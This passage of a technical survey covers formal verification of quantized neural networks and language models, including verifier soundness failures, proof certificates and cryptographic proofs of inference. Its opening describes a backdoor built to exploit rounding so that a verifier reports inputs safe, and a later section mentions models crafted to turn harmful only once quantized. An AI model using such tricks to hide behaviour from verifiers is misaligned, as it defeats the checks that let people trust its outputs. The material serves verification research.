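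They then used this neuron as the switch for a backdoor in a digit classifier. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network changes its answer to the next digit. Since the test allowed changes of up to 0.1, every image was attackable. MIPVerify reported that only 4.38% were attackable, the same figure as without the backdoor.

In quick trials with other verifiers, Neurify reported all 1,000 test images as safe, nnenum reported 180 of 980, and RefinePoly reported 33 of 980. ReluVal correctly handled a simpler network with the same trap but could not process the digit classifier.

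This trap would not work in an ordinary 8-bit integer network. With a 32-bit accumulator, every sum is small enough for double precision to represent exactly, and the clamp after each layer keeps values from growing to 2⁵⁴ across layers. Integer-programming verifiers for such networks still have the tolerance problem.

### What has improved since 2021

Zombori and colleagues proposed randomly changing every weight by about one part in a billion before verification. This turned the backdoor off permanently in about half of cases. When it stayed on, MIPVerify detected it on 98.3% of test images. But this defence is specific to their attack, and neither paper reports a general repair of MIPVerify. In 2025, Szász and colleagues found that MIPVerify and seven other verifiers still missed some of their backdoors.

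Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. To look for them, Zhou, Shen and colleagues trained 26 networks with a total of 206 hidden counterexamples (*SoundnessBench*, 2024). The networks give the wrong label at the chosen inputs by only a small margin and resist attacks elsewhere, so the usual searches don't find the counterexamples. Any claim of proof for one of these cases must be false. The test revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

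Zhou and colleagues also describe a case from the 2023 competition in which Marabou reported that it had proved every property in one set of problems. These results later turned out to be unsound because of how Marabou used an external solver. Such errors could also affect the verification of quantized networks, because EQV takes its bounds from Marabou. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a version of SoundnessBench among its benchmarks, so the competition can now catch some false proofs that no other tool refutes.

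### Exact and outward-rounded arithmetic

A solver can avoid rounding errors by computing with exact fractions, but Jia and Rinard doubted that this would be fast enough for neural networks. The solver can instead round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which takes less computation.

In July 2026, Tsao and Talbot's *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* compared verifiers on nine problems, with five minutes per problem and the tools' searches for attacks switched off. PyRAT rounds outwards on an ordinary processor but not on a graphics card. It settled one problem on the processor. On the graphics card it gave three answers, two of which were false proofs. α,β-CROWN also gave two false proofs when it ran on a processor, although it had made no errors on this benchmark with its competition settings, which include attacks. Tsao and Talbot's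 own solver, JET, rounds outwards on both kinds of hardware. It made no errors but settled only two problems.

For integer networks, exact arithmetic is much easier. Bit-vector solvers already use it, and a verifier can compute interval bounds with integers too.

### Proofs that another program can check

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that verifiers are usually too complex to verify directly. A verifier can instead output a proof certificate to be checked afterwards, so that only the much simpler program that checks it has to be correct.

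For a bit-blasted network, the certificate can be a list of clauses that the SAT solver derived. Suppose the formula consists of "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or c" and "not a or not c", and the solver's list contains the single clause "a". To verify this clause, the checker assumes that a is false. Then b must be true by the first clause and false by the second, which is a contradiction, so a must be true. But if a is true, c must be true by the third clause and false by the fourth, so the formula has no solution. Real certificates can be enormous, but the checker only has to repeat simple steps like these.

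Linear programs have an even shorter kind of certificate, a list of multipliers. The two-input neuron from earlier can't output less than 0.75 on the permitted inputs, so the integer program with *y* ≤ 2 has no solution. The certificate is the middle column:

| Constraint | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≥ 5 | 3 | 3x₁ ≥ 15 |
| x₂ ≤ 3 | 2 | 2x₂ ≤ 6 |
| s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ | 1 | s ≥ 9, using the rows above |
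| y ≤ 2 | 4 | 4y ≤ 8 |
| y = r + 1 | 4 | 4r ≤ 4 |
| s ≤ 4r + 3 | 1 | s ≤ 7 |

Since *s* can't be both at least 9 and at most 7, the property is proved. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes checking such multipliers in exact arithmetic, so that rounding errors in the solver that found them don't matter. If the solver split the problem into cases, each case needs its own certificate.

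Marabou can produce proofs, but its built-in checker also uses floating-point arithmetic. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes the first certified proof checker for neural network verification. In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) combined Marabou with the SAT solver CaDiCaL to produce proofs in a standard format that an independent program can check. They report valid proofs in the vast majority of cases.

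Producing proofs takes extra time and memory. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the proofs tend to be large and that verifiers have to switch off some optimizations to produce them. The best method in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and checking 30% to 88% faster on average. It usually added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

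These tools were built for real-valued networks. For binarized networks, Yang and colleagues' 2025 solver produces certificates that treat each neuron as a single constraint. For networks with several bits, the results described earlier include verdicts and running times but no certificates, so it is unclear how much computation certifying an 8-bit result would take. Much of the software needed for such certificates exists. Henzinger and colleagues used CaDiCaL for their 6-bit networks, and its current versions can produce proofs. A complete certificate would also have to cover the translation from bit-vectors to gates.

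### Formally verified certifiers

Another option is to prove that the certifier itself is correct, which is realistic for methods as simple as the Lipschitz check. Murray proved his theory of floating-point certification in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, taking a few standard facts about matrices as axioms. But the certifier he used in his experiments is a separate, unverified Python program. The certifier he attacked, by Tobler and colleagues, has a verified implementation, but its guarantee holds only for networks that compute in exact arithmetic.

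Murray's certifier takes milliseconds per input. It is more than ten times faster than ERAN, which he believes is the only other public verifier that accounts for floating-point rounding in networks of this size. However, the theory behind Murray's certifier doesn't cover integer networks, because it requires activation functions without jumps, and rounding to integers creates jumps.

### Testing the encoding

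A proof certificate shows that a formula has no solution, but the formula may not describe the device accurately. For example, a verifier that used the misprinted condition in Henzinger and colleagues' paper could produce a valid certificate for a false property.

A developer can test an encoding by fixing the input to a specific value and running the solver twice. In the first run, the formula also fixes the output to the one the device produces, and it should be satisfiable. If it isn't, the encoding excludes an output the device does produce, so the verifier may miss counterexamples. In the second run, the formula requires any other output, and it should be unsatisfiable. If it is satisfiable, the encoding allows an output the device never produces for that input.

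### Reading a table of results

Papers on quantized networks report their results in different ways. Before comparing two percentages, it helps to check the following:

- Which numbers have the stated bit width? Some tools quantize only the weights, and some tests use pixels with far fewer than 256 grey levels.
- How many hidden neurons and layers does the network have? Some papers count the input pixels as neurons.
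- How large is the permitted change, and in what units? On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, one grey level is about 0.004, and a change of 0.1 is about 25 levels.
- What was the time limit per problem, how many threads did the solver use, and does the average time include timeouts?
- How many cases were left undecided? On EQV's largest network, the share reached 92%.
- Does the encoding match a real device's rounding, bias, accumulator and clamping? If the paper tests only its own simulation, a developer has to compare that simulation with the device before relying on the proof.

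## What stops these methods at a quantized language model

The largest 8-bit network that an exact, bit-precise verifier seems to have handled has 668,672 weights. Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, has about 32 billion, roughly 48,000 times as many. Language models also use different arithmetic and a type of layer that is much harder to encode. Their inputs and outputs are text, so it is hard even to write a specification.

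### Weights stored in 4 bits but multiplied in 16

Integer encodings describe a device that multiplies small integers and rounds each sum back to a few bits. Many compressed language models instead use *weight-only quantization*, in which memory holds 4-bit weights and the processor expands them to 16-bit floating-point numbers before multiplying. This saves memory, but the values that pass between layers are floating-point numbers, which the integer encodings don't cover.

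*Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (Chen, Beyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example, Nvidia's NVFP4 format. Each 4-bit code stands for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. Every 16 neighbouring weights share a scale in the 8-bit format E4M3, and the whole matrix shares another, so a weight takes up about 4.5 bits. If the two scales multiply to 0.01, a weight of 0.034 is divided by 0.01 to give 3.4, which rounds to 3 and reads back as 0.03. A weight of 0.047 reads back as 0.04, because there is no code between 4 and 6. In the paper's experiments, the embeddings, the normalization steps and the output layer stay in bfloat16. The name "INT4" can refer to storage alone, as in the same study's INT4 models, which have 4-bit integer weights and bfloat16 activations.

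Other models also quantize the activations, to 4 bits or to an 8-bit format such as E4M3, E5M2 or plain integers. The scales may then depend on the input. *IntAttention* (2025) divides the largest absolute value by 127 to get the scale. If the largest value is 12.7, the scale is 0.1 and an activation of 0.26 becomes 3, which stands for 0.3. If a different word raises the largest value to 25.4, the scale is 0.2 and the same activation becomes 1, which stands for 0.2. The encodings described earlier treat the scale as a constant, so a verifier would also have to encode a maximum and a division by an unknown.

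Solvers can model floating-point hardware bit by bit. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) does so for tensor cores, the matrix units in Nvidia's graphics chips, and uses a solver to find inputs that reveal how they round. Tests with these inputs confirmed that the hardware adds half-precision products in single precision. But the sums in a language model are too long for this method. The solver Bitwuzla needed more than 19 hours for a sum of eight 4-bit floating-point products, and multiplying a hidden state in Qwen3-32B by a weight matrix requires sums of 5,120 products.

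### Results that depend on other people's requests

A server usually processes several requests together in a batch. According to *LLM-42* (2026), graphics processors split long sums differently depending on the batch size, so the order of additions for one prompt, and therefore the rounding error, can depend on how busy the server is.

The resulting differences rarely change which token (a word or part of a word) has the highest score. But if two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can reverse their order, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that the rest of the text can then diverge. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), thousands of completions requested from OpenAI's models with fixed random seeds differed at only a small number of token positions. The differences can also be large. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That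 Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) cites earlier work in which outputs diverged significantly between batch sizes and types of graphics processor, even though the model always chose the highest-scoring token. Comparing only the texts misses some of the variation, so *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compares token probabilities instead.

A proof therefore has to fix the order of the additions or cover every order. To fix the order, a provider can use the routines described in *DiFR* (2025), whose results don't depend on the batch. The same model, software and device then always give the same output, but many providers use several types of processor and their own software. Covering every order is easy for one sum, because Murray's error factor for 5,120 products added in single precision is only about 0.0003. But the device may then round the total to bfloat16, where neighbouring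 numbers differ by up to 0.8%, so a tiny difference between two totals can become a much larger one in the next layer's input.

Mixture-of-experts models have a more serious version of this problem. They send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. If each sub-network has limited capacity, the ones a token gets can depend on the other requests in the batch, as *DiFR* points out. The output can then depend on those requests too, so a proof would have to cover every possible batch.

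### Attention multiplies unknowns

In the networks described so far, every multiplication involves a known weight. Attention also multiplies unknowns by each other. It computes a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v* for every token, each of them a list of *d* numbers. The output at token *i* is

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_r e^{s_{ir}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}$$

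The middle formula is softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

In a 1,000-token prompt, every token attends to itself and all earlier tokens, which makes 500,500 pairs. If each layer has 32 attention heads with 128 dimensions each, computing the scores takes 500,500 × 32 × 128 multiplications, or about 2 billion per layer, and weighting the values takes as many again. The largest verified 8-bit network has 668,672 multiplications, about 3,000 times fewer than one layer's scores, and each is by a known weight. With 8-bit queries and keys, standard multiplier circuits for one layer's scores would contain about 131 billion AND gates. A solver can't simplify these circuits as it does multiplications by known weights, so Liew's result about the difficulty of multiplication becomes a concern.

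The count is much lower if most of the prompt is fixed. If only the last ten tokens can vary, the keys and values of the first 990 are constants. Only 55 pairs then have two unknown members, so the scores in each layer need 225,280 products of unknowns.

An integer linear program has no operation for such products, so a verifier has to enclose them between planes. Suppose *q* and *k* are single numbers between −1 and 1. Two valid upper limits for their product are

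$$qk \le q - k + 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad qk \le k - q + 1$$

At *q* = 0.5 and *k* = −0.5, the product is −0.25, the first limit is 2 and the second is 0. Using both limits for every product would quickly produce too many cases, so an earlier verifier always used the first. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses a weighted average of the two and adjusts the weights until the proof succeeds.

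Even the better of the two limits can be loose. At *q* = *k* = 0, both are 1, but the product is 0. Over 128 dimensions, this error adds up to 128, or about 11.3 after dividing by √128. The exponential turns that into a factor of about 80,000. If each number can vary by only 0.1 in either direction, the error in the score is about 0.11 and the factor is 1.12. Verification may therefore work for small changes in one layer but fail a few layers later, once the ranges have widened.

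Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solved one part of the problem exactly. Suppose three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 4, and every score lies between −1 and 1. The smallest possible weighted average occurs when some scores are as high as possible and the others as low as possible, which leaves eight combinations. They proved that only combinations that raise the smallest values first can be optimal:

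| Scores set to 1 | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| none | 2.33 |
| that of value 1 | 1.43 |
| those of values 1 and 2 | 1.66 |
| all three | 2.33 |

For 1,000 tokens, this leaves 1,001 combinations to check instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

### How far verification of small transformers has got

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested their method on artificial attention problems of increasing length, with a fixed permitted change of 0.02:

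| Tokens | Earlier softmax bound, proved | Exact softmax bound, proved |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.8% | 18.0% |
| 8 | 2.3% | 5.3% |
| 16 | 0% | 0.7% |
| 32 | 0% | 0% |

No method that uses only a separate range for each score can get a tighter bound. To do better, a verifier would have to track how the scores depend on each other and on the values.

The method did better on easy image tasks. A one-block transformer that distinguishes the digits 0 and 1 read each image as 49 patches. The model had labelled all the tested images correctly, and the method proved 92.5% of them robust to changes of 0.03. With all ten digits and 16 patches, the share was only 1.2%. A general verifier that searched case by case had ten minutes per problem, but in the two settings reported it proved fewer instances than the new method, which took less than 0.1 seconds. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi write that exact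 methods do not scale to ordinary softmax attention.

Liu and colleagues verified larger models that judge whether a review is positive. The models had up to six layers and 512 numbers per token, and one of the architectures was TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. The permitted change affected a single word. On the six-layer models, Liu and colleagues could prove robustness for changes up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier verifier could. But the models of one to six layers used a simplified normalization step that skips the variance calculation, which avoids another division by an unknown.

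All of these proofs are about real arithmetic. None covers a quantized transformer, and none covers a model that generates text.

### Error bounds that become useless

One could bound how far quantization moves the model's outputs instead of encoding the whole model. Chen and colleagues measured the error in Qwen3-32B after rounding its weights to NVFP4. The final hidden state, from which the model computes its token scores, changed by an average of 24.5% of its length on three collections of text, but accuracy on six benchmarks fell by an average of only 0.43 percentage points.

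Suppose a verifier could prove that the error never exceeds a fraction ρ of the hidden state's length. Let *h* be the hidden state, and let *w*ₐ and *w*ⱼ be the weight vectors of the top token and a rival. Leaving out the final normalization, the gap between their scores is (*w*ₐ − *w*ⱼ) · *h*. The top token is then certain to stay ahead only if

$$(w_a - w_j)\cdot h \;>\; \rho\,\lVert w_a - w_j\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert$$

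For example, let *h* have length 100 and *w*ₐ − *w*ⱼ length 1. With ρ = 0.245, the score gap must exceed 24.5. An error of the same length in a random direction would typically change the gap by only about 0.27, because random directions in 5,120 dimensions are almost perpendicular. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that quantization rotated the input to the output layer by 12.5 degrees on average but changed its angle to a token's weight vector by only 0.16 degrees. A bound based on length alone must allow for the whole error pointing towards the rival, so it could confirm only very confident predictions.

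A proved bound would also be much larger than 0.245, which is only an average of measured errors. In the trained model, the new error from each block of layers tends to oppose the error from earlier blocks and partly cancels it. When Chen and colleagues reversed this effect in 32 of the 64 blocks, the final error grew to 8.4 times its normal size. On the web texts they used, the normal error is about 15% of the hidden state's length, so the enlarged error is longer than the hidden state. An error that long could cancel the hidden state completely, and a verifier that tracks only the error's length can't rule this out, so its bound proves nothing. If the bound allows every block to magnify the error by 10%, it grows by a factor of about 446 over 64 blocks.

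Better verifiers could track the direction of the error, as QEBVerif's symbolic variant does for small networks. But no verifier could prove that quantization never changes the top token here, because it did so at between 8.3% and 12.7% of positions, depending on the texts. A proof would have to concern a weaker property, or only inputs where one token scores well above the rest. It would also have to cover rare failures, such as the roughly 0.3% of positions that Chen and colleagues left out of their main averages because the lengths of the original and quantized hidden states differed by more than half at some layer.

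### A task that needs every bit

Quantization can also remove an ability altogether. *Every Bit Counts* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, 2026) proves that for every number of bits *p*, there is a task that a one-layer transformer can do with *p* bits of fixed-point precision but not with *p* − 1. The task is to decide whether two strings of 2*p* − 1 binary digits are equal, given that the first is not the larger number.

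For *p* = 4, the strings have seven digits. The transformer has one attention head, and each token's value is a single number, so the head's output is one sum divided by another. These two sums must hold all the head's information about the first string. With 3 bits each, they have at most 64 combinations, but there are 128 possible strings, so two different strings must produce the same combination. If the second string is the larger of these two, the transformer gives the same answer whether the first string is the smaller or the larger one, and one of those answers is wrong. With 4 bits there are 256 combinations, and Chakrabarti and colleagues construct a transformer that is always right.

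They also trained small one-layer transformers on a similar task and then rounded them. The table shows average accuracy over ten training runs, where guessing would give 50%:

| Digits per string | 32-bit floating point | 8-bit integers | 4-bit integers | E4M3 | E5M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100% | 100% | 72% | 86% | 73% |
| 50 | 100% | 99% | 74% | 88% | 59% |
| 100 | 100% | 94% | 59% | 71% | 60% |

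The results varied widely between runs, and the theorem can't explain all the losses. By the paper's formula, these transformers have room for 40 bits of information at 4-bit precision, yet they did badly on 15 digits. Rounding a trained network evidently destroys abilities that another network of the same precision could have.

Real models are probably far from this limit. By the same formula, a layer with 32 heads of 128 dimensions has room for 16,512 bits at 4-bit precision. The theorem also applies only when every operation uses the low precision, which is not the case in weight-only quantization. No comparable result exists for models with several layers.

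### From one token to a whole answer

Words have no obvious equivalent to a slight change in a pixel's brightness, so Liu and colleagues vary a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model, within a region. Almost all the points in that region correspond to no word. If only one token can change, running the model on every alternative is simpler. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this takes 100,000 runs, and the result is exact for the arithmetic used in those runs. If five tokens can change, there are 10²⁵ combinations. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, note that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every text in the set, and the number of texts grows exponentially with length.

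The outputs are also a problem because the model adds each token it chooses to its input. Even if a verifier proves that the reply to a certain set of prompts always begins with a refusal, the model could still comply two sentences later. To cover a 200-token reply, the verifier would have to encode 200 steps, each of which picks the highest of perhaps 100,000 scores. If the model samples its tokens at random, the verifier would also have to treat the random numbers as inputs.

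Small differences between the original and quantized models also add up over a reply. If each token had an independent 10% chance of changing, about one 100-token reply in 38,000 would stay the same. Real changes are not independent, and many are harmless. Chen and colleagues gave both models the same preceding text at every position, so their figures do not measure how much two complete replies would differ.

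### What engineering could change

Developers can already specify a transformer's arithmetic exactly. *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (2026) describes a chip whose operations are all specified to the bit, with a software model that matches it byte for byte. *Pretraining Transformers with Quantized Softmax in Attention* (2026) describes a method that looks up exponentials in a table instead of computing them and needs only one division per row of scores. It also reports that *IntAttention*, which uses this method, ran up to 3.7 times faster than 16-bit attention on an Arm processor, so arithmetic that is easier to verify need not be slower. For verification, the quantization scales would ideally be constants.

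The formula would then be exact but still enormous. Better solvers might handle a small transformer in which only a few tokens can vary. Ordinary progress in solvers is unlikely to be enough for a model with billions of weights and a freely chosen prompt, since adding a second hidden layer of just 32 neurons already made the image classifiers much harder to verify.

Engineering can't make a property provable if quantization has made it false or if nobody can express it as a formula. For example, "the reply contains no dangerous advice" has no agreed mathematical definition. A developer could train a second network to classify replies and verify the two together, but the proof would be about that network's classifications, which may be wrong.

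## What can be certified about a compressed language model

No existing method can prove that a large quantized model replies acceptably to every prompt, but weaker guarantees are available. A provider can prove which function produced a particular reply, or bound the error of a single step while the model runs. A tester can estimate how often the compressed model behaves differently from the original. These guarantees are easy to confuse, but none can replace another.

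### Identical bits on every machine

The simplest way to check a reply is to run the model again, which works only if the second run is guaranteed to produce the same bits. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) presents tritify, a program that runs language models using only integers. Karim notes that avoiding floating point does not by itself guarantee identical bits, because the program must also fix its integer widths, rounding, overflow handling and order of operations.

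Karim ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on an Apple M3 Max and on an AMD server processor, using the same 512-token text. The two sets of output scores had the same SHA-256 hash, which would almost certainly differ if even one bit of the scores did. He also split a model with 107 billion parameters across three machines and got the same bits as on one machine. He has shown bit-identical results on graphics processors only for a single matrix multiplication.

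The integer version is still a different function from the floating-point one. Its highest-scoring token matched the floating-point reference at 509 of the 512 positions, and the other three were near-ties. The largest score error Karim measured on this text was 0.21, so the two versions had to agree wherever the top token led by more than twice that, or 0.42. The error could be larger on another text.

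This arithmetic is reproducible but hardly compresses the model. Each weight has about 19 bits of precision, and the integer codes of the 107-billion-parameter model take up 427 GB, about twice as much as 16-bit weights would. Anyone checking a reply also needs the weights and enough computing power to repeat the run.

### Proofs that a given model produced a reply

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to repeat the run. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that the provider first commits to a model with a short fingerprint that fixes its weights, then proves that each response came from that model.

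*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) does this bit for bit for models with about 30 billion parameters. It first replaces the model with a fully specified integer function. Matrix multiplications take 8-bit inputs, exponentials come from a fixed table, and if two tokens tie for the highest score, the function picks the one with the smaller index. The scale of each row of activations depends on the input, but it is always the smallest power of two that brings every value in the row within ±127 when the row is divided by it. For the values 300, −88 and 40, the scale is 4, so they become 75, −22 and 10.

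The proof also covers the sampling and where the reply ends. The random numbers depend on a value the client chooses, so the server can't keep drawing until it gets a convenient answer. Without a rule for stopping, a server could cut a correct reply short and it would still pass.

The reason such a proof is quicker to check than to produce is that random tests can replace most of the work. Suppose a server claims that

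$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

where the last entry should be 50. The client picks a random vector, say (2, 3). Multiplying it by the second matrix and then by the first gives (104, 236), while the claimed product gives (104, 239), which exposes the error. For large matrices, this takes far fewer multiplications than computing the product. Sable uses a more elaborate relative of this test, called a sumcheck.

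Overflow is a danger here too, because the proof system does its arithmetic modulo a prime *p* of about 2.1 billion. If *p* were 17, a server could claim that 5 × 7 = 1, since 35 and 1 leave the same remainder when divided by 17. Sable therefore proves limits on every quantity. For example, a sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit numbers stays below 2²⁹, so it can't wrap around.

Solberg measured the following on a single graphics processor, with verification on one processor core:

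| Model | Tokens | Proving time | Size of proof | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | 398 s | 346 MiB | 40 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 4,096 | 122 s | 165 MiB | 27 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 16,384 | 669 s | 477 MiB | 56 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | 85 s | 106 MiB | 20 s |

For Qwen2.5-32B, proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer function, and about 90 times as long as running an ordinary 8-bit floating-point version. At public prices, the first proof in the table costs 6.4 cents. The proofs also leak information about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct the whole model. Solberg therefore recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public.

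### What exactness costs in accuracy

Sable's integer function is less accurate than ordinary 8-bit quantization. In the next table, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and "same token" is the share of positions where the highest-scoring token matches the 16-bit model's. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Arithmetic | Perplexity | Same token | MMLU | GSM8K |
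|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16-bit | 5.151 | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| | Ordinary 8-bit integers | +1.6% | 93.9% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| | Sable | +8.3% | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16-bit | 7.444 | – | 81.8% | 93.9% |
| | Ordinary 8-bit integers | +1.7% | 92.4% | 81.8% | 94.2% |
| | Sable | +6.6% | 82.4% | 80.4% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16-bit | 8.455 | – | 79.6% | 92.7% |
| | Ordinary 8-bit integers | −0.4% | 95.5% | 79.5% | 92.1% |
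| | Sable | +1.9% | 88.7% | 78.0% | 91.4% |

For Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg traced about a third of the loss to the 8-bit queries and keys in attention. Using 12 bits for them would remove 37% of the perplexity gap, but he estimates this would make proving 1.3 times slower at 4,096 tokens and 1.7 times slower at 16,384.

Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, found a similar pattern across nine language models quantized for cryptographic proofs. Accuracy depended much more on the precision of the activations than on that of the weights. In several large models, the main cause of the accuracy loss was the lookup table for one step of normalization, and a finer table for that step alone restored nearly all the accuracy. They also found that fewer bits do not make proving proportionally faster, so the usual reasons for choosing very low precision don't apply here.

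### Larger models and floating-point servers

FlashProve, the system Anthropic released in November 2026, handles a much larger model and keeps its weights secret. According to Solberg, it proves results for a 4-bit release of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 401 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them per token. By default, each proof covers only one token, the one most likely to follow a 1,024-token text. The integer version of the model differs from the 16-bit model on 6.8% of tokens in one collection of text and 9.4% in another.

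A provider that serves a floating-point model can't use either system without switching to the integer function. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead checks random samples of the floating-point computation, allowing each sampled block a small rounding error. If at least half of the computation is wrong, the probability that 105 samples all miss it is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵, which is small enough to deter even a provider that makes 2⁶⁴ attempts.

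In exchange, the system gives a much weaker guarantee than a bit-precise proof of the reply. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, on every response and still pass. Lowering the threshold to a tenth raises the number of samples from 105 to 691 for each of the three things the system checks, and makes proving 6.6 times slower. The system can still expose a provider that secretly quantizes the whole model, because that affects most of the computation.

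### A correctly computed reply can still be harmful

A proof of inference shows that *z* = *f*(*x*) for one prompt *x* and one reply *z*, not that *f* meets a specification. If a model gives someone instructions for making a poison, Sable can prove beyond reasonable doubt that the model produced them, but the proof doesn't show whether the model should have.

The proof also covers only the integer function. A developer who tested the 16-bit model for safety can't assume the results hold for the function in a Sable proof, since the two functions rank different tokens first at 11% to 18% of positions. Attackers can even build models that seem harmless at full precision but produce harmful output once quantized, so developers should run safety checks on the quantized model.

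Proofs of inference would be more useful if someone had also proved that the committed function has some property for all permitted inputs. A proof of inference would then show that the user's output came from that function and not from a cheaper substitute.

### Bounding the error of one attention step

A server can also measure its own quantization error as it runs. *Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* (Calver, 2026) does this for the *KV cache*, which stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. For Llama 3.1-8B with 128,000 tokens of context, a 16-bit cache takes about 17 GB. Calver's system keeps 8-bit keys and 4-bit values on the graphics processor and the 16-bit originals in the computer's main memory.

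Rounding to the nearest value changes each number in a key by at most half a step. If $\sigma_c$ is the step for position *c* in the key and *q* is the query, a score can therefore be off by at most

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2\sqrt d}\sum_{c=1}^{d} |q_c|\,\sigma_c$$

With 128 positions, every $|q_c|$ equal to 1 and every step equal to 0.02, Δ is about 0.11.

The system divides the cache into blocks of 16 tokens and uses the 8-bit scores to estimate how much attention each block receives. It then fetches the 16-bit keys for the most important blocks, aiming to cover 99.5% of the attention. The estimate may be wrong, but only within limits. An error of Δ changes each exponential by a factor of at most $e^{\Delta}$, and the sum it is divided by can change by the same factor in the other direction. The true share of attention on the remaining blocks is therefore at most

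$$e^{2\Delta}\,(1 - 0.995)$$

which is about 0.63% in the example. The system normally fetches at most 128 blocks. In short contexts it often reaches this cap, and the bound then has to use whatever coverage it achieved.

The values need a separate bound. When the system rounds a block, it records the largest resulting error, η. The output of attention is a weighted average of the values, so its error from this source is at most the weighted average of the η's. For example:

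| Block | Share of attention | Largest value error η | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

The total is 0.019. Fetching the 16-bit values for block B would reduce it to 0.009.

If the bounds are too loose, the system fetches more 16-bit keys or values. It also compares the ranking of the most important blocks before and after the correction, and recomputes the attention head from the originals if the rankings differ. As a last resort, it recomputes the whole layer with the ordinary 16-bit routine. The default settings use rules of thumb to decide when to fetch values, so the system logs the total value error but doesn't enforce a limit on it. Calver describes a stricter setting that enforces one.

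These safeguards use up much of the memory that quantization was meant to save. Because of the extra scales and offsets, the compressed cache is still 56% of the size of the original, which also stays in main memory and takes up about 16 GB there.

The bound also limits the difference between the quantized result and that of the same attention routine run on 16-bit keys and values, so it does not cover differences from a standard routine that adds numbers in a different order.

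The bound also does not cover the model's reply. Llama 3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so a 100-token reply involves 102,400 attention results, and Calver has no theorem that combines their bounds into a bound on the whole reply. On language modelling and retrieval, his system matched the 16-bit cache to within noise. On tasks such as tracking the values of variables or extracting words, it did measurably worse in short contexts, even though the checks were running. Stricter settings remove this loss but reduce the compression.

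A similar bound for rounded weights needs no monitoring but is very loose. If a layer adds up 5,120 inputs of size 1 and rounds its weights in steps of 0.01, the sum can be off by up to 25.6. If the rounding errors were independent, the typical error would be about 0.2.

### Estimating average behaviour

Statistical certificates avoid the problem of combining errors by testing complete replies. If a tester draws 10,000 prompts at random from a company's traffic and the quantized model fails a check on 120 of them, then its failure rate on that traffic is below about 1.4%, with 95% confidence. This method works for a model of any size, whereas SimCert's guarantees do not yet cover transformers.

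The guarantee depends on the sample resembling actual use. If 5% of real prompts are of a kind missing from the sample, and the model fails on all of them, the failure rate could be about 6.3%. An attacker who searches for prompts that make the model fail can push the rate much higher.

Tokens within a text are not independent, so a tester can't treat 300,000 predictions as separate trials. Solberg resampled 145 whole passages. This left an uncertainty of about 6% in the perplexity of each version of Qwen2.5-32B, mostly because some passages are harder than others. Comparing the versions passage by passage removed most of that variation and put Sable's increase in perplexity between 7.3% and 9.5%.

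A model's behaviour can also change a lot while its average score barely changes. On GSM8K, Sable's version of Qwen3-32B scored only 1.7 points below the 16-bit model. But 527 of its 1,319 answers began in a rambling, step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the 16-bit model, a change that a certificate for accuracy would not have detected.

### Exact results for small input sets and components

Exact guarantees may still be possible when the input set or the component is small. The following two examples are inferences from the published methods, not reported results.

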